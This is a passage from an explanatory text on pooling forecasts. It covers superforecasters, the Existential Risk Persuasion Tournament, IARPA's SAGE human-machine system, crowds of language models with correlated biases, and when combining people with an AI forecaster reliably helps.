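About half of the superforecasters' advantage over each group therefore came from less noise. The project's earlier publications had emphasised their skill at picking up subtle clues, but that skill accounts for less than a fifth of the gain in either row. Although the researchers designed the probability training to reduce bias, it worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Among people working alone, training improved scores by 7.0 percentage points, of which 6.2 came from less noise.

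If noise is the main problem, matching forecasters with opposite biases matters less, because pooling reduces independent noise whatever the forecasters' biases. The tournament also had few groups with opposite biases to combine. Most of the ordinary groups on average overestimated the probability of changes from the status quo, so mixing trained people with untrained ones, or teams with individuals, would have left much of that bias in place.

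In about the last ten days before an outcome, however, superforecasters' average probability of change fell below the true rate, while that of ordinary trained teams did not. The researchers suspect that superforecasters answered 0% too readily because they were trying to win. Combining the two groups' forecasts might have cancelled some of this bias, although the ordinary teams would also have added more noise.

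However, the model may classify some opposite biases as noise, because it counts only a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low as bias. An extrapolator whose forecasts are too high after rises and too low after falls could have no average bias, and the model would then treat the excess variation in her forecasts as noise. It treats overconfidence the same way. The researchers acknowledge that their noise term may include systematic effects they did not model, although they tested the model on simulated and experimental data to make this less likely. So the half of the superforecasters' advantage attributed to noise may not come entirely from avoiding purely random error.

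### Superforecasters and domain experts

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were superforecasters and others were experts in these fields, two groups that might have been expected to err in different directions. The groups disagreed about how fast technology would advance. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while domain experts gave a 9% chance.

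*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. Their forecasts were therefore not independent, although the groups' final forecasts still differed widely on some questions.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes the biggest surprises. The table compares four of them with the midpoint between the two groups. MATH is a test of AI systems on mathematics problems.

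| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Midpoint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 5.45% | Happened |
| AI reaches the level it achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 15.35% | Happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50/kg | $3.50/kg | $4.00/kg | $7.50/kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.46 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

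On the Olympiad question, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.955 and domain experts 0.835. The midpoint of their forecasts scores 0.894, only 0.001 better than the average of the two scores, because both groups thought the event very unlikely and gave similar forecasts. Extremizing would have made the pool worse. A factor of 2 would have lowered the midpoint from 5.45% to 0.33% and raised its Brier score to 0.993.

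Both groups also erred in the same direction on each of the other questions in the table. Domain experts expected faster progress than the other group in both AI and climate technology, and they were closer to the truth on AI but further from it on climate technology. Relying on either group alone in 2022 would therefore have worked well in one field and badly in the other. The midpoint of the two groups' forecasts was always more accurate than the worse forecast but never more accurate than the better one.

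Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. This gain was more than five times the gap between the groups, so pooling many people mattered much more than choosing the right group. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. There was weak evidence that the pooled forecasts beat the no-change formula, but not that they beat the trend formula. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities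 that move slowly, conditions that favor extrapolation.

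## SAGE, a system that pooled volunteers with statistical models

If a formula that extends the current trend can forecast about as well as a crowd, combining the two might produce better forecasts than either alone. IARPA tested this idea in 2018 and 2019, several years before researchers began pooling people with language models. The machine forecasts in its test came mostly from statistical models, which couldn't process news articles.

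IARPA (2017) launched the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to improve forecasts of elections, wars, disease outbreaks and economic figures. According to IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC)*, people have cognitive biases and can answer only a limited number of questions, while statistical methods can cover many questions but often handle unusual or new issues badly. These weaknesses are different but not opposite, so the agency was not specifically looking for biases that cancel.

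IARPA hired teams from HRL Laboratories, Raytheon BBN and the University of Southern California, according to ExecutiveBiz's *IARPA Awards Contracts for Research on Human-Machine Geopolitical Forecasting Tech*. The programme's manager, Goldstein (2016), had set out the plan in *HFC Proposers' Day*. Teams would face 350 to 500 questions a year, more than three times as many as in IARPA's earlier tournaments, so they would have to decide where people's time was most useful. They would be measured against a crowd of people working without models. Goldstein ruled out entries that simply averaged different forecasts.

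Each question had two to five possible answers, and forecasters divided 100% among them. Some questions were yes-or-no, and others asked which range a number would fall into, such as Hungary's long-term interest rate in July 2018. The competition's Brier scores use the same doubled scale as Mellers and colleagues. They add up the squared errors on all the answers and run from 0 to 2, so giving 50% to each answer on a two-answer question scores 0.5.

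When the answers were ordered ranges, the scoring rule penalized a near miss less than a wide one. If a figure landed in the highest of three ranges, someone certain of the middle range would score 1, and someone certain of the lowest would score 2. The testers scored every forecast on each day a question was open and averaged the daily scores.

### How SAGE worked

The University of Southern California's team built SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events), which Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) describe in *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*. For the 2018 trial, IARPA's testers recruited unpaid volunteers through blogs, websites and other forecasting platforms. Too few of them were active, so the testers added paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the 2019 trial, every SAGE participant was a paid worker, who earned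 $20 a week for making at least five forecasts and could win small prizes for accuracy.

For each question, SAGE looked for a matching series of past figures. In 2019 it found one for 177 of the 398 questions. The standard model was ARIMA, a family of formulas that predict a series from its own recent values, changes and errors. Software chose the version for each series. SAGE turned the model's projection into probabilities by assuming its errors follow a bell curve. For example, if the model projected an interest rate of 2.9% with a typical error of 0.2 points, the chance of a rate above 2.8% would be 69%.

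ARIMA is an extrapolator only in a broad sense. It assumes that a series will keep behaving as it has, so if past rises have usually faded, it forecasts a partial reversal. Unlike the lamp shop's extrapolator, it doesn't inherently give trends too much weight.

Some forecasters saw a chart of past figures and the model's projection, which they could follow or ignore. For each question, SAGE then combined the most recent 40% of forecasts, giving more weight to people who had good records, updated often in small steps or wrote longer explanations.

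Finally, SAGE added the model's own forecast to the pool. In the version that did best in 2019, the model had the same weight as eight people of average skill on questions with a data series, and as four on other questions, which had cruder models. The model's share of the total weight therefore fell as more people answered. On a question with a data series, its share was half if eight average people had answered and a tenth if 72 had.

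### The 2018 trial

In *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, Beger and Ward (2018) analysed three months of forecasts from the first trial, in which their own software had produced SAGE's model forecasts. On the questions that had a model, the model scored 0.39, the same as paid workers who saw neither a chart nor a model. Volunteers who saw neither scored 0.28, and those who saw only the chart scored 0.23. Volunteers who saw both scored 0.32, which suggests the model misled them.

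That group of volunteers also did worse on questions for which SAGE had no chart or model, scoring 0.38 against 0.31 for volunteers who never saw either. This gap is wider than the one on questions with a model, so the group may have been weaker to begin with. Beger and Ward estimated that seeing a chart helped slightly and seeing a model hurt slightly, but both effects were tiny compared with the differences between individuals.

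The model and the people did well on different subjects.

| Subject | Questions | Model | Paid workers | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict events, five possible answers | 4 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Boko Haram killings in Nigeria | 2 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Hacking incidents | 2 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Oil production | 5 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Food price index | 3 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

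The model did better on subjects where someone had to add up individual events to get a series, which most people couldn't easily do. People did better when they could find more recent or more accurate information. For Iraqi oil production, for example, the official figures were in monthly reports that SAGE's software couldn't easily read, so the team used a substitute source that put output in the wrong answer range. Some of these differences are probably due to luck, because there were so few questions on each subject.

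### How far volunteers followed the model

A manager who adjusts a sales forecast starts from the model's figure, but SAGE's volunteers mostly stayed with their own. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, compared volunteers who saw the model's projection with volunteers who saw only the chart. They treated the second group's forecasts as what the first group would have believed without the model, and assumed that

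forecast = α × own belief + (1 − α) × model's forecast

On average α was 0.86, so volunteers gave the model's forecast only 14% of the weight. A volunteer who believed an event had a 40% chance and saw a model forecast of 70% would answer about 44%.

Volunteers who saw the model also disagreed less with each other, with a forecast variance of 0.052 against 0.073 for the others. The lower diversity does not in itself harm the pool here. If everyone moves 14% of the way towards the model, their average also moves 14% of the way, just as if nobody had seen the model and SAGE had added it to the pool afterwards with 14% of the weight. Showing people a model therefore gives a different result from adding it to the pool only if they follow it more on some questions, or if some people follow it more than others.

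Abeliuk and colleagues found that more skilled forecasters gave the model a baseline weight of about 15%, and less skilled ones about 7%. The skilled group also followed the model more when it was outperforming most people.

Less helpfully, volunteers also followed the model more when it agreed with them. A volunteer who put "yes" at 65% would give more weight to a model at 80% than to one at 40%, although only the 40% forecast could offset an overconfident "yes". This confirmation bias was nearly twice as strong among less skilled volunteers.

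Whether volunteers shifted their forecasts too little toward the models' forecasts depends on how good the models were. When Abeliuk and colleagues simulated more trust in the models, forecasts improved on questions where the model was good and worsened at least as much where it was poor. They conclude that people were right to rely mostly on their own beliefs unless they had strong reason to expect the model to do better.

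The Bates–Granger formula gives a rough check on the 14% weight. In Beger and Ward's data, the model scored 0.39 and volunteers with only a chart scored 0.23. With errors of those sizes, a 14% weight on the model would be ideal if the correlation between the model's errors and a volunteer's were about 0.66. Above 0.77, the ideal weight would be zero. Correlations that high are common, so 14% was not obviously too low.

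### The 2019 trial against a human-only crowd

In 2019, 547 people used SAGE and another 538 from the same pool of workers used a separate platform with no charts or models. Benjamin and colleagues report that SAGE's best official version scored 0.3065, which was 9.8% lower than the 0.3398 scored by the best version of the human-only pool. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* rounds this to a 10% gain in accuracy. Both scores are the best of many versions, so each probably looks a little better than it would on new questions. *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (Mesch, 2020) reports that SAGE also beat the two systems it competed against that year.

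Benjamin and colleagues then rebuilt the gain of 0.0333 step by step, starting from the best human-only pool.

| Change to the pool | Gain so far | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Use SAGE's method of combining people's forecasts | 0.010 | 31% |
| Add the forecasts of SAGE's own users | 0.032 | 97% |
| Add the models' forecasts | 0.0333 | 100% |

The first step came mainly from extremizing less. SAGE's best version pulled the crowd's average towards equal chances early in the season and extremized it only lightly by the end.

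Adding the models' forecasts directly to the pool accounted for only 3% of the gain, but the models may have contributed more through the people who saw them. Adding SAGE's users accounted for two-thirds of the gain, and about 65% of those users could see model forecasts. That step also doubled the number of people in the pool. Some of SAGE's users had received training, and some had used a system that gave them personalized question recommendations, which cut scores by up to 7%. The headline comparison is therefore between two crowds with models and one crowd without, so it can't show how much of the gain the models caused.

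On just the questions that SAGE's strongest model covered, the pooled forecasts of people who could see model projections scored 6% better than those of people who couldn't. Adding the model's forecast to the pool improved the score by 2% to 3%. Seeing model projections therefore seems to have helped more than adding the model's forecast to the pool, but neither effect was statistically significant on its own.

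Pooling could also add less once people had seen the model's forecasts. Suppose 40 people of average skill each gave the model 14% of the weight in their own forecasts, as the 2018 volunteers did. The model would already make up 14% of their average, and adding it with the weight of eight people would raise its share only to 28%.

Individual forecasters gained little from SAGE. After adjustment for question difficulty, the median score was better on the human-only platform than in any of SAGE's groups. Only skilled forecasters did better when they could see the models, so most of SAGE's advantage appeared after it combined people's forecasts.

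### Different mistakes, but not necessarily opposite ones

Benjamin and colleagues also compared the models with people on 153 questions. The best model averaged ARIMA and exponential smoothing, which projects a weighted average of past values. It beat a simple average of people's forecasts but was slightly less accurate than the best pool of people who had not seen any model. A few very bad model forecasts, some due to faulty data, explain part of this gap.

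Across these questions, the correlation between the model's scores and the human pool's scores was only 0.3, so they tended to do badly on different questions. Averaging them protects against the worst mistakes of each, and Benjamin and colleagues think much of the benefit came from this.

However, the formulas for averaging use the correlation between errors, while the 0.3 is a correlation between Brier scores, which measure the size of an error but not its direction. If the model were always 10 points too high when the crowd was 10 points too low, their scores would be identical even though their errors cancelled. The 0.3 is evidence that people and extrapolating models make different mistakes, but not that their biases are opposite.

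Another way to use those differences would be to choose people for some questions and the model for others. Benjamin and colleagues found that SAGE did best on questions with two answers and worst on those with several answers in no natural order, but topic, region and duration made no consistent difference. They also found no clear signs of when a model would beat the human pool. Late in the trial, an algorithm learned to spot model forecasts that were worse than giving every answer an equal chance, with an accuracy of 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.60 at spotting those that would beat the human pool.

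Huang, Abeliuk and colleagues (2020), in *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation*, had more success with a neural network that weighted each forecast by who or what had made it, when, and how the question was worded. On 375 questions from the competition, it scored 0.251, against 0.304 for the best of three more conventional averaging methods (lower is better). They repeatedly trained the network on four-fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest, so it may have learned from questions that closed after the ones it was forecasting, which a live system couldn't do. The improvement also came from weighting a mixture of people and models better, so it doesn't show how much the models added.

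The models were most useful when there were few forecasters. When Benjamin and colleagues deleted the forecasts of randomly chosen people, pools that included a model lost less accuracy than pools of people alone. They think the system's real advantage is that it can answer more questions with the same number of people, but they tested this by deleting forecasts, not by running a larger tournament.

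## Crowds made only of language models

Language models can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so they could fill a pool when human forecasters are scarce. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes, which *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested on models from three companies.

### Three models with the same lean

Spiro gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had closed between 2019 and 2025, and asked each model for a single probability. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 11.8, 7.1 and 14.0 percentage points respectively. Their errors were also correlated, with correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaging 0.77.

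Claude had the best Brier score of the three, 0.161, while GPT-4o scored 0.183 and Gemini 0.182. The published scores, leans and correlations imply that the average of the three forecasts would have scored about 0.150, better than any single model but far worse than the Metaculus crowd's 0.084. The average lean towards "yes" was 11 points, which accounts for about 0.012 of the pooled score. Adding more models with the same lean wouldn't reduce that part, but someone who knew about the lean could correct it by lowering the pooled forecasts.

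Spiro describes the models as a single oracle with noise, and calculates that three of them are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters (the usual formula gives 1.2). Spiro cites earlier research in which people's errors had correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. But on yes-or-no questions, two forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even if they share no information. The forecasters in the tournament example had independent clues that were right 70% of the time, yet their errors have a correlation of 0.84, because the part of the outcome that neither could foresee affects both. So the models' errors could have a correlation of 0.77 without the models thinking alike. Their shared lean towards "yes" is better evidence of a common mistake.

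Spiro queried the models in 2025, so some of the outcomes may have been in their training data. To check for this, Spiro excluded 154 questions that all three models answered correctly with more than 95% confidence. On the remaining 414, the average correlation was almost the same, at 0.78, and the models' Brier scores were worse, between 0.21 and 0.25. This filter can't distinguish leaked answers from easy questions, and it misses outcomes that were in only one model's training data.

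A pool could cancel a shared lean if it included models that lean the other way. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models on scenarios that required inferring a probability. Fourteen were too optimistic and two, both from Anthropic, were too pessimistic. A plain average of all 16 would still be optimistic, but an even mix of optimistic and pessimistic models might not be. An optimistic model doesn't always lean towards "yes", because some questions ask about bad outcomes such as bankruptcy. The size of the bias also depended on the scenario, so two models that offset each other in one scenario might not in another.

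### Did the models' bias reach human forecasters?

If people consult language models before they forecast, human crowds could pick up the models' bias. Mixing people with models would then cancel fewer errors. Spiro looked for signs of this in two ways.

One test used 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Spiro compared the Metaculus crowd's last forecast before that November with its first forecast after the start of February 2023, to see whether it had moved towards the answers that the three models later gave. It had moved slightly towards them, with a correlation of 0.20. But the models' answers partly reflected what eventually happened, and the crowd was also learning about those outcomes. Once Spiro allowed for this, a crowd 10 points away from the models' answer moved only about 0.23 points towards it, which was not distinguishable from no movement.

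The test was too weak to rule out influence. It had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the effect would have to be nearly three times as large for that chance to reach 80%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their answers are only a rough guide to what ChatGPT would have told people in early 2023. If their training data included the outcomes, hindsight would also be hard to separate from influence. Because the Metaculus crowd forecast is a median, a few people copying ChatGPT would barely change it.

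Spiro's other test compared the crowd's bias with the models' bias across five subjects. On questions that closed before ChatGPT's launch, the two biases were largest in roughly the same subjects, with a correlation of 0.87. In technology, both the crowd and the models were 25 points too high. Spiro concludes that the models learned their biases from human writing. If the models' bias had then spread to the crowd, the correlation should have been stronger on questions that closed after the launch, but it was −0.28.

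However, five subjects give only five data points, one subject had just six questions after the launch, and the change between the two periods was not statistically significant. The early resemblance could also have a simpler explanation. People and models were forecasting the same events, and only 16 of the early questions were about technology. If unusually few of those 16 ended in "yes", almost anyone's forecasts would have looked too high.

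### Disagreement and offsetting errors

When models make similar mistakes, adding one that disagrees with them can help if it has different information, but it may disagree only because it is worse.

Suppose a model, like the forecasters in the tournament example, has a clue that points the right way 70% of the time. Alone, it scores 0.210. The table shows the result of averaging its forecasts with those of each of three possible partners.

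| Partner | Partner's own score | How often the two disagree | Score of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the same clue | 0.210 | never | 0.210 |
| Has an independent clue | 0.210 | 42% of the time | 0.193 |
| Answers 70% or 30% at random | 0.290 | 50% of the time | 0.230 |

The random partner disagrees with the first model most often, and adding it makes the pool worse than the first model alone. When two models with equally good clues disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so it makes sense to average their forecasts. But when the random partner disagrees with the first model, the first model is still right 70% of the time. Judging whether disagreement is useful requires outcomes as well as forecasts.

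In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at Mantic, a London forecasting company, tested five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament for AI systems. The models were Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with extra training on forecasting questions. Each model answered every question three times, using background material gathered in advance.

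They then scored all 101 possible combinations of five forecasts per question, with no more than three from one model. On their scale, answering 50% earns 0 points and being certain of the right answer earns 100. The best combination had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

Aitchison and colleagues measured how much each model mattered by comparing this team with the best team that excluded it. Excluding Grok 4 made the score about 1.7 points worse, even though Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own. Excluding the specially trained model made it about 0.6 points worse, and excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro made it less than 0.1 points worse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave such similar forecasts that either could replace the other, and combining just those two improved on the better one by at most 0.6 points.

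Aitchison and colleagues attribute Grok 4's value to its low correlation with the other models. They measured diversity as the distance between two models' probabilities, or how much the models disagreed. This disagreement was mostly useful because all five models were about equally accurate, and the diversity theorem favours the pool with more disagreement when accuracy is similar. A much weaker model that gave equally unusual answers might not have helped.

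Aitchison and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They consider the order of the models robust and the sizes of the differences only indicative, but 113 questions may be too few to settle even the order. For example, if the rest of the team had given 5% to an event that happened and Grok 4 had given it 80%, Grok 4 would have raised the pool from 5% to 20%. That one question would have added about 1.8 points to the team's average, as much as Grok 4's whole contribution. The researchers also chose the best team using the same questions on which they scored it.

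Another limitation is that each forecast a model contributed to a team was the average of its three answers, even if the team had only one forecast from that model. The comparison therefore shows how to weight the models but doesn't test how much a second forecast from the same model adds.

### Can two weaker models beat a stronger one?

Someone who can't afford the best model, or isn't allowed to use it, might combine two cheaper ones. Peng and colleagues tested this with past forecasts by 70 models on ForecastBench. They formed 16 overlapping groups whose members had all answered at least 1,000 of the same questions, and identified the strongest model in each group. They then tried all 1,121 pairs of weaker models.

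Their most successful method was learned linear pooling, which multiplies each forecast by a weight and adds the results. They fitted the weights on a random half of each group's questions and tested them on the other half. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model. With three models this rose to 12 groups, but with four or five it was 11 again.

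However, Peng and colleagues picked each group's winning pair by its score on the test half. A group of 18 models has 136 pairs of weaker models, and the best of 136 will look good partly through luck. Someone forecasting new questions would have to choose a pair beforehand, so the share of all pairs that matched or beat the strongest model is a better guide to what to expect from a pair chosen blindly. That share was 28%, but only 6% with plain averages. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison is retrospective. They also used the test half to pick the strongest model, which makes it harder to beat, but they had far fewer models than pairs to choose from.

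The weights were not fitted on the test half, but the split could have been cleaner. Some ForecastBench questions come in related sets, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities or in only one, and a random split can put questions from the same set in both halves.

Still, luck can't explain all of the result. In one group of nine models, 27 of the 28 pairs formed from the eight weaker models matched or beat the strongest model, Claude 3 Opus. Since nearly every pair did this well, the gain probably doesn't depend on finding two models whose errors offset each other.

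The weaker pairs' advantage may also come from correcting a lean towards "yes" like the one Spiro found. The weights don't have to add up to one, so the rule can lower every forecast. In one group, the winning pair had weights of 0.53 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.13 for GPT-4o. If both models answered 60%, the pooled forecast would be about 40%. In the five groups where weaker pairs won most clearly, the winning weights added up to between 0.66 and 0.79.

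Finance questions provide the clearest example. One winning "pair" gave Mistral Large a weight of zero, so the pool was just Claude 3.5 Sonnet's probabilities multiplied by 0.54. It scored 0.201, against 0.247 for the strongest model in the group.

To check whether rescaling alone could explain their results, Peng and colleagues recalibrated each weaker model separately. The best recalibrated model matched or beat the strongest model in 7 of the 16 groups, but it matched or beat the best pair in only 2. Pairing therefore seems to add something beyond rescaling, although they picked both the best pair and the best recalibrated model on the test half. They did not recalibrate the strongest model, so some of the pairs' advantage over it may come from the correction.

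### Learned weights and remembered answers

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, was more careful about outcomes that models might have seen. He asked 15 models, without internet access, for the probabilities of 254 statements from Manifold Markets, a prediction market that uses play money. Of these, 94 were resolved after 1 September 2025, by which time every model's training data had ended. He fitted learned pools on the other 160 and tested them on the 94.

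Leaked outcomes made the larger models look much better than they were. On Douven's original set of 208 statements, most of them older, the average of ten commercial models had a Brier score of 0.254, and the average of five small models run on a local computer had a score of 0.345. On the 94 newer statements, the scores were 0.312 and 0.340. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second to ninth among the 15 models, though 94 statements are too few for a stable ranking.

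Learned pools did better than simple ones on the newer statements.

| Forecast | Brier score on the 94 newer statements |
|---|---|
| Median of the 15 models | 0.343 |
| Plain average of the 15 models | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

Logistic regression adds up the models' probabilities with learned weights and converts the sum into a probability. This method and the neural network both beat every individual model, and Douven concludes that learned pools exploit differences between the models' errors. But every individual model did worse than always answering 50%, and the best pool did only 0.009 better than that. Most of the improvement over the plain average could therefore have come from making overconfident forecasts more cautious.

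A simple formula that Douven extracted from the neural network fits this explanation. It subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference into a probability between 27% and 73%. If both models give the same probability, the formula returns 50%, whatever that probability is. It scored 0.243, almost as well as the logistic regression with all 15 models.

The logistic regression gave nine of the 15 models negative weights, so the pooled forecast fell when one of theirs rose. As with Bates–Granger, a negative weight can help when a weak model makes much the same mistakes as a better one.

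Douven also found that models whose errors were less like the others' tended to get larger weights, positive or negative. The correlation was 0.48, but with only 15 models, chance alone would produce one that strong about 7% of the time. The weights were almost unrelated to accuracy.

The models' plain average was also much less accurate than Manifold's traders. On the 208 statements it scored 0.266 (lower is better), while the market price in August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended, scored 0.132. Douven did not compare the learned pools with the market. In an earlier study, twelve models matched the people in a forecasting tournament. Douven sees no conflict with that result, because those people forecast once and Manifold's traders kept updating.

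### Models that read one another's forecasts

People in the Good Judgment Project's teams became more accurate by discussing questions. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tried something similar with groups of three models on 202 questions from the Metaculus tournament that Aitchison and colleagues used. Some groups had one copy each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had three copies of the same model. Each model made a forecast, read the other two models' forecasts and reasons, and forecast again.

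In some groups, all three models received the same background information, and in others each received a different part of it. The table shows the logarithmic score of each group's median forecast, where lower is better.

| Group | Background information | Before reading | After reading | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Split | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
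| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Split | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Mixed groups improved by about 4% after the models read one another's work, while groups of copies got slightly worse. Only one of the four changes was statistically significant, and it would not have been if Schneider and Schramm had corrected for running four tests, which usually means requiring a p-value below 0.0125. They also did not directly test whether mixed groups improved more than copies. When all the models had the same information, mixed groups were ahead by 0.024 before the reading, so using different models helped about as much as the reading did.

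Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies share the same biases, so a copy's forecast offers no outside view. Reading others' forecasts can also make matters worse if models simply follow the majority. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports a test of 13 models on a different kind of task, in which seeing others' choices shifted every model's choices. On average, the shift was about four times as large as in an earlier experiment with people when popular choices were displayed prominently, and nine times as large when they were not. The comparison is rough because the human experiment used different materials. GPT-5 came close to the human level when popular choices were prominent, and models that reason step by step before answering were less easily swayed.

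Copies of one model may still help each other if they read different evidence. In Schneider and Schramm's experiment, splitting up the information made little difference, but the information itself didn't significantly improve the models' forecasts. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) had better results on 250 Polymarket questions in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*. They gave every copy the most relevant documents and divided the rest among them. The copies then exchanged arguments and supporting documents, but not probabilities, so that none could just move towards another's number.

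This system's Brier score was 13% better than that of the best alternative, and 18% better on 231 questions from another benchmark. Most of the gain disappeared when all the copies read the same documents. In a simplified calculation by Li and colleagues, the errors of two copies have a correlation of 1 if the copies rely entirely on shared evidence and 0.5 if they rely equally on shared and private evidence. Dividing the evidence makes the copies' disagreement useful because each has information that the others lack.

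Pooling did not remove the copies' shared overconfidence about "yes", so Li and colleagues moved any pooled forecast above 30% halfway back towards 30%, which turned a 70% forecast into 50%. They chose these settings using the same Polymarket questions they tested on, which makes the 13% figure look better than it should, but they kept the settings unchanged for the other benchmark.

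## How far people and language models make the same mistakes

Dividing the evidence among copies of one model makes their disagreement more useful. People and language models already have different evidence, since a person may know an industry firsthand and a model has read far more than any person could. But models learned from human writing, so they may have picked up human mistakes along with human knowledge. Even a very accurate model adds little to people's forecasts if it makes the same mistakes they do.

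### When an AI of unknown quality is sure to help

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can count on gaining from an AI without knowing how accurate it is. People often don't know, because models keep changing and people keep using them in new fields. A scientist can easily compare a model's predictions for many experiments with her own, but she has to run the experiments to find out how accurate the model's predictions were. Gaining here means that the person does better with the AI than alone, which is a lower standard than complementarity in the stricter sense, where the person with the AI must do better than either the person or the AI alone.

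Suppose she measures all forecasts as distances from the usual figure, has already calibrated her own, and adds b times the AI's forecast to hers. Her expected squared error changes by

b² × V − 2b × C

where V is the variance of the AI's forecasts and

C = (covariance of the AI's forecasts with the truth) − (covariance of the AI's forecasts with hers)

Giving the AI's forecast a little weight helps a forecaster if that forecast's covariance with the truth is greater than its covariance with her own forecast. She can calculate the second covariance from the two sets of forecasts. She doesn't know the first, but Byun and Wilder suppose that she will at least assume a minimum for it.

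The AI's forecasts can resemble hers because both follow the truth or because both contain the same noise. Separating these two reasons gives

C = m × (covariance of the AI's forecasts with the truth) − (covariance of the two forecasters' noise)

where m is the share of the variation in the truth that her own forecasts miss. If the two forecasters' noise is uncorrelated or negatively correlated, C is positive as long as the AI is better than useless and she is less than perfect. If their noise is positively correlated, the first term has to outweigh it, which takes a strong AI or a person who misses a lot. Byun and Wilder see relying on the AI in that situation as a step towards automation, since it mostly reflects the person's weakness.

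For example, suppose monthly lamp sales vary around their usual level with a variance of 100. A manager's forecasts explain 60% of that variation, so her expected squared error is 40. The AI's forecasts also have a variance of 100, and the manager assumes that their correlation with sales is at least 0.5. The table shows the most her expected squared error could be if she gives the AI a suitably cautious weight.

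| Correlation of the two forecasters' noise | Guaranteed squared error |
|---|---|
| −0.24 | 31 |
| 0 | 36 |
| 0.24 | 39 |
| 0.47 or more | 40 (no guaranteed gain) |

The guarantee would fail at a correlation of only 0.19 for a better manager, whose forecasts explain 90% of the variation, but would hold at any correlation for one whose forecasts explain 20%.

An AI that comes without a guarantee may still be useful, but the manager can't tell whether to add some of its forecast to hers or subtract some, as with a negative Bates–Granger weight. Someone who knew exactly how accurate the AI was could gain from its forecast in either case.

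Forecasters who expect trends to continue and forecasters who expect them to reverse have negatively correlated errors, so a manager who extrapolates would do well to find an AI that expects reversals and is right more often than chance. Byun and Wilder prove similar results for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund a project, and for noise that doesn't follow a bell curve.

### Errors in predicting social science experiments

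Byun and Wilder then checked whether real errors are negatively correlated. One test used 43 survey experiments in social science. Other researchers had already asked people to predict the size of each experiment's effect, and Byun and Wilder asked GPT-5-mini to do the same. The correlation between people's errors and the model's was positive but modest, at 0.216.

They also tried to push the correlation below zero by changing the prompt. Some prompts asked the model to guess how people would go wrong and correct for it, and others asked it to reason differently from a first attempt. A contrarian prompt asked for an "unreasonable" prediction in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. Of the 12 combinations of prompt and task they tried in this test and one on ForecastBench, only the contrarian prompt on the social science experiments produced a negative correlation.

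The table gives squared errors for the social science experiments. Rescaling people's own forecasts reduced their error from 0.0104 to 0.00524.

| Prompt | Model alone | Correlation with people's errors | People and model combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0285 | 0.216 | 0.00510 |
| Predict and correct people's error | 0.0230 | 0.175 | 0.00520 |
| Reason differently from a first attempt | 0.0185 | 0.213 | 0.00519 |
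| Contrarian | 0.0351 | −0.338 | 0.00490 |

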